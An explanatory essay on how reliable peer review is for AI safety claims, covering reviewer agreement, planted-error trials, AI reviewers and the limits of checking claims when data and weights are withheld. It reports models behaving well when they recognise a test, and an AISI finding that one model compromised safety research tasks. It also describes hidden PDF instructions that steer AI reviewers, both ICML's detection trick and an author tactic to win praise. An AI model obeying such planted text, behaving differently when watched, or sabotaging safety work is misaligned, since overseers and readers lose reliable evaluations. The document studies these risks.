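- *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer put them in the same order 61.0% of the time. A coin toss would manage 50%.
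- *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found a correlation of just 0.16 between pairs of reviewers at a 2023 conference on computational neuroscience, where they scored abstracts for impact and clarity.

Huang simulated committee decisions from public scores and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. When Huang checked the simulation against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it underestimated how often the committees had disagreed, so the true rate at ICLR may be somewhat higher.

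Adding reviewers makes the average score more reliable, but slowly. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers. For a single reviewer, this was between 0.18 and 0.29. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the average score of *k* independent reviewers has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). To reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call good, the funders would need roughly 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

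If AI safety papers were like these grant applications, the average score from the usual three reviewers would have a reliability of only 0.40 to 0.55. With eight reviewers, as DeepSeek-R1 had, it would be 0.64 to 0.77. The confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would be slightly less reliable than that, even with its maximum of seven members. The comparison is loose, because grant reviewers judge plans and safety reviewers would judge evidence, but it suggests that readers shouldn't put much weight on scores from only two or three reviewers.

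### Whether disagreement is a fault

In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012), the philosopher Carole Lee argued that low agreement doesn't necessarily discredit reviewers, because editors often choose them for different expertise. A statistician may object to a paper's analysis while a biologist admires the experiment, and both may be right. Experts in the same subject can also reasonably differ about what a criterion such as "significance" means or how much it matters.

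Bornmann and colleagues quote Bailar's view that too much agreement is a sign of badly chosen reviewers, some of whom are redundant. An editor who asked three biologists to review a paper on bioweapons uplift might get unanimous reports that don't establish whether the test was statistically sound.

Differences in expertise can't fully explain the disagreement, though. If they were the main cause, reviewers should agree much more when they all judge the same thing, such as a paper's methods. But William Scott's 1974 study of manuscripts at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* found low agreement on design and analysis as well as on whether to publish. Lee's argument also works best for reviewers on the same committee, whom an area chair can choose to complement one another. In the NeurIPS experiments, two whole committees still disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, though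 both should have had a mixture of expertise.

The grant data also count against the simplest version of the argument. Scores from reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject differed by about 15% more than those from general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected the subject experts to agree more. Consistent habits of individual reviewers, such as a tendency to disagree with colleagues, accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, and more than half of the variation remained unexplained. Some of that may be the reasonable disagreement Lee describes and some may be inconsistency, but the data can't separate the two.

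A more direct test is to give two suitable experts the same criticism and ask each whether it is correct. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, did this with 908 criticisms, some written by people and some by AI, of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The experts agreed 85.8% of the time, but they judged most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28.

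Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is so common, and Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, on which agreement was 0.82. But if both experts called the same share of criticisms wrong, the published figures imply that when one rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only about 36% of the time. Experts checking safety claims can have the same problem if most claims are sound, because they can agree about nearly all of them and still disagree about which few are unsound.

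Reviewers also look for different things. In the same study, when two people reviewed a paper, about 44% of one reviewer's criticisms concerned a part of the paper that the other had also criticised, but only about 26% were the same as one of the other's. This supports Lee's view that a second reviewer adds something new. It also means a flaw may go unnoticed if the one person who would have spotted it isn't on the committee.

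An editor who accepts Lee's argument should therefore be wary of averaging reviewers' scores. If one reviewer of a safety paper says that the scoring model misses dangerous answers and two others never mention it, the editor needs to find out whether the objection is right, even if the vote is two to one in favour of the paper.

### Agreement on acceptance and agreement on truth

None of the conference studies measured whether reviewers agreed that a paper's claims were true. Two committees can both believe a result and disagree about whether it is interesting enough to publish. They can also both reject a paper when one thinks it is wrong and the other thinks it is dull. The 0.34 figure might therefore understate or overstate agreement about truth.

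After the 2021 experiment, the chairs asked area chairs and their senior colleagues why the committees had disagreed. They received answers about 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. But in some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. These cases matter most for safety claims, but Beygelzimer and colleagues do not say how many there were.

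Under their rule on fatal flaws, the chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered a flaw in each to be fatal. For two other papers, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the chairs accepted both on conditions that the committees agreed on. Even after reviewers find a problem, they may disagree about how much it undermines the result.

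Agreement among reviewers doesn't show that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that choose papers by counting their references. The committees would agree perfectly without assessing the papers' quality. Reviewers of a safety claim could all make a more plausible mistake, such as failing to consider whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

Cortes and Lawrence also tested the 2014 reviewers' judgment by comparing their scores with the papers' later citations. Scores had almost no relation to citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Safety review mostly needs to catch bad claims, but this finding doesn't show that reviewers can do so, because citations measure influence and a false claim can be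 very influential.

### An experiment for safety claims

A version of the NeurIPS experiment could directly measure whether reviewers agree on which claims are true. The organisers would collect perhaps 200 safety claims about open-weight models, and a separate team would check them by rerunning the tests. About half the claims should be unsupported, and the organisers could plant errors if necessary to reach that share. If too few were unsupported, reviewers could agree on nearly every claim just by approving them all.

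Two panels of three reviewers would then judge each claim, with neither panel knowing about the other. Reviewers would answer each of the four questions about vetting separately, from whether the authors report the test fully to whether "safe enough" follows. "Cannot tell" should be allowed, since a reviewer who lacks the evidence would otherwise have to guess. Reviewers should also give their reasons, because two panels that reject a claim for unrelated reasons haven't really agreed.

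The organisers could also vary what the panels see. For a random half of the claims, both panels would get only the paper and its supplement. For the rest, they would also get the prompts, the model's answers and the scoring records, as a confidential panel might. Comparing the two halves would show whether the extra material makes reviewers more accurate, more consistent, or only more confident.

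The results should include kappa for each question, to show how much the verdict depends on the choice of reviewers, and, separately, the share of unsupported claims that each panel passed, to show how far to trust a favourable verdict. With 200 claims, a kappa of 0.4 would have a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, which is small enough to distinguish it from the 0.11 for ethics flags. Comparisons between the two halves would be less precise.

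The work looks manageable. In Kim and colleagues' study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, and the 2021 experiment increased the NeurIPS committee's workload by about 10%. Each safety claim would take longer to judge because reviewers would have to study test protocols and records.

Finding the right answers would be harder. Even after the organisers have run further experiments, experts may dispute whether a test measures the danger. The organisers could measure how far reviewers agree on whether a model is safe enough, but could not mark their answers right or wrong. Including closed models would be harder still, because a company might be reluctant to submit its weakest claims to the experiment.

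## How many errors reviewers find

Two reviewers who agree about a paper may have missed the same mistake. Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting some in a manuscript and counting how many of them each reviewer reports. Medical journals ran the best-known trials of this kind in the 1990s and 2000s, and several groups now use the method to test AI reviewers.

### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

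For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a paper about a fictitious migraine drug trial, with ten major errors, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who replied, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors on average, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%.

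Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, and nobody commented on more than five, according to the summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses reviewers found. One group did not know it was in an experiment and did about as well as the rest, so the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low scores.

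*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest trial, in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers each received three papers over several months. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They were best at spotting biased randomisation, a flawed way of deciding which participants get which treatment, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject a paper had noticed it.

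These averages could underestimate how well reviewers detect errors in ordinary review, because a reviewer who has found three fatal problems has little reason to look for a fourth. They could also overestimate it, because only 48% of the eligible reviewers agreed to take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

Reviewers usually made the right recommendation even though they missed most of the errors. On the second paper, 76% of reviewers with no special training correctly recommended rejection. But a reviewer can miss most of the errors in a paper with nine major ones and still find enough to reject it. A safety paper might have only one major error, such as a scoring model that misses dangerous answers.

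### What training changed

The same trial tested whether training helps. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-study package, and a third got nothing. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that on the second paper the untrained group caught an average of 2.13 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-study group 3.14. About six months later the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each group's initial performance.

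Training had a clearer effect on recommendations. On the second paper, 92% of the self-study group recommended rejection, a higher share than in the untrained group, and the gap was similar on the third. Training may have made reviewers more willing to act on the errors they found. It could also have made them harsher in general. The trial can't separate these two explanations because it included no sound paper that reviewers could wrongly reject.

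Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reviewed ten trials published up to April 2022 and found that training led to little or no improvement in the quality of reviews. Only one trial, with 418 reviewers, measured error detection. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7, but Cochrane has low confidence in that difference. Emails reminding reviewers to use reporting checklists also made little or no difference to how completely authors reported their work. A new checklist may therefore not be enough to make reviewers of safety claims more thorough.

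Longer training may do more. In another study presented at the 1997 congress, reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote somewhat better reviews, though people who seek out such training may differ in other ways that explain the result. An editor handling a safety paper would probably do better to find a reviewer who already knows how to test models than to give a generalist a one-day course.

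### What a favourable review is worth

The *BMJ* figures allow a rough estimate of how much a reader should learn from a paper passing review. A reviewer who finds 2.58 of nine errors on average catches each with a probability of about 0.29. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a safety claim is sound, and that an unsound claim has one decisive flaw. Each reviewer misses the flaw with probability 0.71, so three independent reviewers all miss it with probability 0.71<sup>3</sup>, or 36%.

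Out of 100 such claims, 80 are sound and pass. About seven of the 20 unsound ones also pass. So about 80 of the 87 claims that pass are sound, and a reader's confidence in a claim that has passed should rise from 80% to 92%. That is a worthwhile gain, although about one in twelve of the claims that pass is still unsound.

Now suppose the flaw is in material the company has withheld, such as a test it never reported. The reviewers cannot see it, so all 20 unsound claims pass along with the 80 sound ones, and confidence stays at 80% however many reviewers there are. If half of the decisive flaws were in the paper and half in withheld material, about 14 unsound claims would pass and confidence would rise only to 85%.

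The estimate of 92% depends on several assumptions, and most of them are generous to peer review:

- **Sound claims always pass.** If reviewers wrongly stopped three in ten of them, confidence after a pass would be 89%.
- **One objection is enough to stop a paper.** In practice an editor can overrule it. DeepSeek-R1's reviewers noticed that the manuscript had no estimate of how easily someone could make the model unsafe, and *Nature* published the paper without one.
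- **Reviewers miss things independently.** If all three always noticed and missed the same flaws, 71% of unsound claims would pass and confidence would reach only 85%.
- **Every flaw is equally hard to find.** Suppose instead that reviewers catch half of all flaws with probability 0.58 and never catch the other half. The average is still 0.29, but three reviewers now miss 54% of flaws and confidence rises to 88%.
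- **Reviewers of AI papers do as well as the *BMJ*'s.** Nobody has run the same trial on safety claims, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Training makes little difference. If trained reviewers find 3.25 of nine errors, the rate Cochrane reports, three of them would miss a visible flaw 26% of the time. Their approval would raise confidence to 94%, compared with 92% without training.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

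To find errors that reviewers had missed in practice, rather than errors planted as a test, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). They told the model to look only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. A second run of GPT-5 then checked each suspected mistake and removed false alarms.

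The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Most were minor, but it flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, which could change a result or mislead a typical reader, in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. In one case, the authors had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. In another, a step in the proof of a theorem did not follow.

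The researchers then checked 316 flagged mistakes from 60 papers by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. To estimate how many mistakes the system missed, they planted 90 in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. If those rates held throughout, the system would have found about 3.9 of roughly 6.5 real mistakes per paper. These estimates are rough because the 60 papers were not typical (each had at least one potentially substantive flag) and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

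The average number of mistakes flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the increase, since the count also rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages. Reviewers may have become less thorough, or authors may have submitted more complicated or more hurried work. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations because they have no count of the mistakes in each paper before review.

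All of these mistakes were visible in the published paper, so reviewers could have caught them. The system did not check experimental design, which matters more for safety. It would find no mistakes in a paper that reported a safety test perfectly, even if the model had behaved well because it recognised the test.

### How well AI reviewers do

If a model can find mistakes that reviewers missed, a journal could use one to check papers before publication. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested this by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The models found nearly all of a first set of errors, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes.

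The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026 and notes that companies have upgraded several of the models since, so the ranking is out of date.

GPT-5.5's 71% detection rate can't be compared directly with the 29% for *BMJ* reviewers, because the papers and errors were different and Litvak did not give the same papers to human reviewers. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, or about 51 comments per paper. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers had faults too, but Litvak did not check them, as an editor would have to.

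Another 2026 benchmark, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues), did measure false alarms. The researchers planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general problems such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. The table gives the share of these errors that some of the twelve systems found. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee's report, and the long one gave detailed instructions on what to check.

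| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical (several models with checking tools) | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
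| PaperAudit-Bench (small open-weight model) | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B (small open-weight model) | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The researchers built Skepthical themselves, so its lead in astrophysics should be treated with some caution, but the gap between the best and worst systems is too large for that to matter much. A journal that says "an AI checked this paper" therefore tells readers almost nothing unless it also says which model it used and what it asked the model to do.

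For every system except the two small open-weight models, fewer than 9% of criticisms of unaltered astrophysics papers were clearly wrong. The stronger systems' mathematical criticisms were much less reliable, and were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in machine learning. Other models and automated checks made most of these judgements, and a person checked the scoring of planted errors for only one paper.

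In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It was the only system required to open each cited paper and compare it with the claim. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have done the same but never did. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models already knew that literature well. So checking the source helped most when the reviewer couldn't rely on what it already knew, and reviewers have even less prior knowledge to rely on when they assess a company's unpublished safety test.

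Both benchmarks are more encouraging than slightly older work. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted 713 errors in machine-learning papers, each undermining a main claim. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, located 39.1% of them when it could name ten suspect passages and 19.2% when it could name three. Newer models would probably do better, but errors that undermine a main claim may also be harder to find than a changed number.

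Small specialised systems still find far fewer errors. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes a small model trained to investigate a paper step by step and log its evidence. Human judges preferred its reviews to competitors' on three of four quality measures. In a separate test, however, its reviews identified only 27% of the logical errors, compared with 21% for the strongest competitor. A review can therefore be specific, well argued and useful to authors while missing most of the errors in a paper.

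How a journal words its request also affects how many errors reviewers find. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model was poor at finding flaws when asked to review a whole paper, but better when asked only to look for errors. People also seem to judge each criterion less well when they assess several at once, as NeurIPS reviewers do. A conference that wanted a safety claim checked might therefore do better to give one person, or one model, only that job.

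### Errors that AI reviewers share

In Litvak's test, all the AI reviewers together caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

But the systems are far from independent. If each of the eleven had missed errors independently at its own rate, all of them would have missed a given error about once in 6,500 times. In fact, they all missed the same 7 errors out of 100. An editor who treated eleven favourable AI reviews as eleven separate opinions would badly overestimate how safe it was to accept the paper.

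All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted a statement that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without it, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but no system did. This is a serious weakness in reviewing safety claims, because companies often leave out the details needed to check them.

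People may be better than models at noticing missing information. A pilot study presented at the Peer Review Congress compared the submitted and published versions of seven articles in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Of the 206 substantive changes made during review and editing, 46% added missing information and only 7% corrected an inaccuracy. Seven articles from one journal are too few to settle the matter, and the journal's editors made or requested some of the changes. Still, the results suggest it would be sensible for models to check the numbers and people to look for omissions.

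A list of required items might also help the models find gaps. Longer instructions raised Gemini's detection rate in Zubeldia and colleagues' test by 25 percentage points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, although the planted errors were mistakes in the text rather than missing information. The claim inventory that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for NeurIPS would supply such a list, and a model could compare each entry with the paper at very little cost.

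### Too many papers and too few reviewers

Conferences are running short of human reviewers, which gives them a practical reason to want AI ones. Bianchi and colleagues note that submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. AI is also making papers faster to produce. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, proofs and draft papers that the researchers estimated they would need months to review. The researchers had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

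Peer review normally assumes that authors have already checked their own work. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that this assumption fails when an author submits more work than one person can check. If agents designed, ran and wrote up a safety evaluation, the reviewer could be the first person to read it closely.

Some reviewers have responded to their workload by handing reviews to a language model, even after promising not to. ICML asked its 2026 reviewers whether they would accept a ban on language models or preferred a rule that allowed limited help, such as polishing a review. In March, the organisers found that 506 reviewers under the ban had used a model anyway, in 795 reviews, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). ICML requires many authors to review in return for submitting a paper. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions,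 because the author reviewing in return for each one had broken the rule.

The organisers used hidden text to catch reviewers who pasted in a model's output. For each paper, they chose two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction to the PDF, hidden from human readers, telling a model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer into the review form would submit both phrases without knowing what they meant. Someone then checked every flagged review by hand, and the organisers put the probability of having wrongly accused even one reviewer at 0.0001.

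The 795 flagged reviews were about 1% of the total, but the method catches only careless reviewers. Anyone who rewrote the model's answer or found the hidden text would not have been caught, and the trick was public knowledge for most of the review period. Agarwal and colleagues did not judge whether the flagged reviews were bad, and some may have been better than the reviewer would have written unaided. However, three reviews written with the same model could miss the same errors, and an editor could mistake them for three independent opinions.

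### How authors could game an AI reviewer

A dishonest author could also use hidden instructions, the trick that exposed ICML's reviewers. In the organisers' trials, most models followed them more than 80% of the time. The organisers asked only for two harmless phrases, though, so models might comply less often when told to praise a bad paper. A 2024 study by Ye and colleagues, cited by Xi and colleagues, found that authors could easily manipulate AI reviewers and that the models favoured papers by well-known authors. A journal can strip hidden text from a PDF before a model reads it, but removing a bias towards famous names would be harder, particularly when everyone in the field can identify the model the paper is about.

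A company can gain an advantage without hidden text by running the likely AI reviewers on its own draft, for a few dollars, and revising until they find no more problems. This helps if the revisions fix the problems, but if the company just deletes a flagged sentence, the paper has one more omission, and omissions are the faults AI reviewers are worst at finding.

The strongest AI reviewers in these tests also run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies whose safety claims a journal would most want to check. Zubeldia and colleagues used models from all three companies to check whether each system had found the planted errors, so that no single company's model decided the result. A journal could also use models from several companies, or at least avoid using a company's model to review that company's paper.

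## What can be checked when data, weights and compute are withheld

AI reviewers, like human ones, can only check the material they have. A company that reports a safety test may withhold the test questions, the scoring rules, the exact model version, the weights or the training data, and few outsiders have the computing power (compute) to train a frontier model. Some of these gaps matter more than others. Outsiders often don't need the weights to confirm how frequently a model refuses harmful requests, but even with the weights they may be unable to confirm why it refuses.

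### What each missing item blocks

Without the data, weights and compute, a reader can usually still judge whether a company reports a test fully, unless the company never mentions the test. The other three questions are harder to answer: whether the company actually got the result it reports, whether the test measures the danger, and whether the result supports calling the model "safe enough".

| Withheld item | What it blocks | What outsiders can still do |
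|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Confirming the number; most judgements about whether the test measures the danger | Run a different test on the same model |
| Scoring rules | Confirming the number; judging whether it counts the right answers as harmful | Score any published answers by their own rule |
| Exact model version | Confirming the number; knowing whether "safe enough" applies to the model people use | Test the current version and look for a large gap |
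| Weights | Measuring the danger from a model without its safeguards | Test the model through the public service |
| Training data | Confirming a claim about training; ruling out memorised answers | Write new questions after the model's training |
| Compute | Confirming a claim about training; matching an attacker who makes a very large number of attempts | Run ordinary tests, or repeat the training on a small model |

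A company can have good reasons to withhold test questions, since publishing them may spread dangerous knowledge or let later models train on the answers. But readers then have little idea what the test measures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 gave results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers can't tell whether the questions required models to recall facts or to plan. Publishing one example question, with any dangerous details removed, would make this much clearer while revealing little of the test.

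Scoring rules can change a result even when everyone uses the same questions. DeepSeek explains in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that a relatively small scoring model gave unreliable results on HarmBench, so it used GPT-4o instead. This was probably an improvement, but R1's score isn't comparable with HarmBench scores from the older method, which readers know only because DeepSeek disclosed the change.

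Outsiders can also unknowingly test a different model from the one the developer tested. The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed Anthropic's documentation for two models released in 2026. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic, without explicitly telling users, had added a background safeguard that lowers performance on advanced tasks. Someone who tested for dangerous abilities through the public service might get a lower score than Anthropic did and not know why. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders could not test either model because a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut both down worldwide.

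Anyone can count refusals without the weights by sending prompts to a public service. But outsiders need the weights, or the company's help, to switch off the filters or fine-tune the model. So withholding the weights matters most for claims about what a thief or a determined user could do with a modified copy.

Withheld training data can also hide contamination in safety tests. A model trained on a public set of harmful requests could refuse those requests but still answer close variants. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

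Statements about training data are the hardest to check from outside. Stanford CRFM quotes DeepSeek's supplement, which describes the base model's data as exclusively web pages and e-books, next to a DeepSeek policy page where the company says it also licenses data from other providers. The two statements may refer to different models, but outsiders cannot find out. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that significant technical barriers still prevent people from verifying such disclosures, even with access to the model, and that the agencies likely to enforce disclosure rules lack the expertise. It advises lawmakers not to require statements that nobody can yet verify unless they also set up a way to check them.

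Even a reviewer with everything in the table could not say whether a model is safe enough without knowing what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues found that none of three companies' model reports gave concrete conditions under which its conclusion about dangerous abilities would be false. A company could state such conditions without revealing any secrets.

### Why compute matters mainly for claims about training

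DeepSeek's figures for R1 show how much more expensive it is to repeat a model's training than to repeat a safety test. The company used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Including the preparation of training examples, the total was 147,000 GPU hours (one chip running for one hour is one GPU hour), or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That total excludes the training of V3, the base model for both, which DeepSeek's 2024 technical report put at about 2.8 million GPU hours.

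DeepSeek's own safety test, by contrast, had 1,120 questions. If a reviewer needed 16 chips for a day to run it, which is probably a generous estimate, that would take 384 GPU hours and cost about $770 at the same rental rate. Repeating the training would take nearly 400 times as much computing, even excluding the base model's training.

If a paper claims "our training cut toxic answers by 80%", outsiders who have the models from before and after the training can cheaply test both and confirm that the rate fell. To confirm that the described method caused the fall, or would cause it again, someone has to repeat the training, ideally several times because results can vary from run to run. Repeating R1's training three times would cost close to $900,000, and a reviewer with that much money would still lack DeepSeek's data.

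Outsiders can partly check a company's method by trying it on a smaller model with their own data. DeepSeek tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model before using it on R1, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. If the method fails on the small model, outsiders have a reason for doubt. Success would show that the method can work, but not that it produced the company's result.

Most safety claims are about the finished model, though. Checking a refusal rate, a red-team result or a claim that jailbreaks fail requires access to the right version and a modest budget. A company can fairly say that outsiders couldn't afford to check its training method, but cost is usually a poor excuse for reporting a refusal rate that they can't verify.

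### How many public claims outsiders can check

Two audits from 2026 measured how often published material is enough to check a claim. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that a reader could verify 21% of them, or about 13, using only what the developer had released with each claim. With so few claims, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if they were a random sample.

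Chaudhury attributes the failures mainly to ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and no access to the setting in which the developer ran it. These reasons are more useful than the percentage. Only the last problem requires a company to give outsiders access. A company could fix the wording and complete most of the description without revealing its weights or training data, and reviewers are well placed to ask for these changes.

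In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, drawn from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, Stanford's platform for testing models. Mahule judged 38.1% of all claims to be well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. Another 28.1% of the safety claims had no real support, and the rest fell in between. Anyone can post a model on Hugging Face, so this sample may not represent the largest companies. The rating is also less strict than Chaudhury's, since a developer can support a claim well without giving readers what they need to repeat the test.

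The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the large companies more directly. Wan and colleagues scored 13 of them on 100 items, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be because they revised the items and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Still, some companies clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, published the amount of compute behind its main model in 2024 but not in 2025.

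Wan and colleagues found that companies run many tests but often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30 points on the study's disclosure list. IBM scored 95, so a business can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure than a company racing to build the most capable model.

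Reed and colleagues compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin led the work on STREAM, so the comparison isn't neutral about the standard's value. The reports also predate STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and none met the other seven. The reporting on individual tests met fewer criteria. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most five of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

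Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate numbers. For example, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores on the six tests, Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the others. The experts had answered a harder version of one test, which favors the model in that comparison. Even so, a reader of Google's report would not have suspected that the model was close to expert level.

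The other example is OpenAI's report on o3. In it, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggests no progress. Each question had one correct choice. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which models must pick every correct choice, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, so a specialist could have asked whether the test was too easy to tell the two models apart, but most readers would have needed a sentence explaining this.

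Simula's review suggests that the problem persisted a year later. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's system card because the results depended on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable in the public service. Simula found similar limits at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with rivals and whether Anthropic's models had seen test questions in training.

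Simula also noticed that Anthropic's system card reported a result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) under a reassuring headline. AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. A peer reviewer could have objected to the headline from the text alone.

### Company papers that *Nature* published without the code

Journals could in principle refuse papers whose authors withhold what reviewers need. But *Nature*, whose editors now urge AI companies to submit their models, has made two well-known exceptions for Google.

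*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., *Nature*, January 2020) reported that Google's model read mammograms more accurately than the radiologists who originally read them. On American scans, it cut missed cancers by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 5.7. The improvements on British scans were smaller. Google did not release the code, saying it depended too heavily on internal tools and hardware.

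That October, *Nature* published a reply by Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues, *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They argued that without the code and a full description of the methods, other scientists could not reproduce the work, which undermined its scientific value. The original paper had left out basic training settings. They accepted that patients' scans might have to stay private, but said this was no reason to withhold the code.

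Nine months after publication, Google's team gave its critics the missing training settings but still withheld the code and the model. The team wrote that the remaining code was of little use outside Google, that releasing medical software without regulatory oversight could lead to misuse, and that a trained model might leak information about the patients whose scans it had learned from. The concern about patients is serious, but all these reasons are about releasing the model to the public, and none explains why a few reviewers could not have tested it in confidence.

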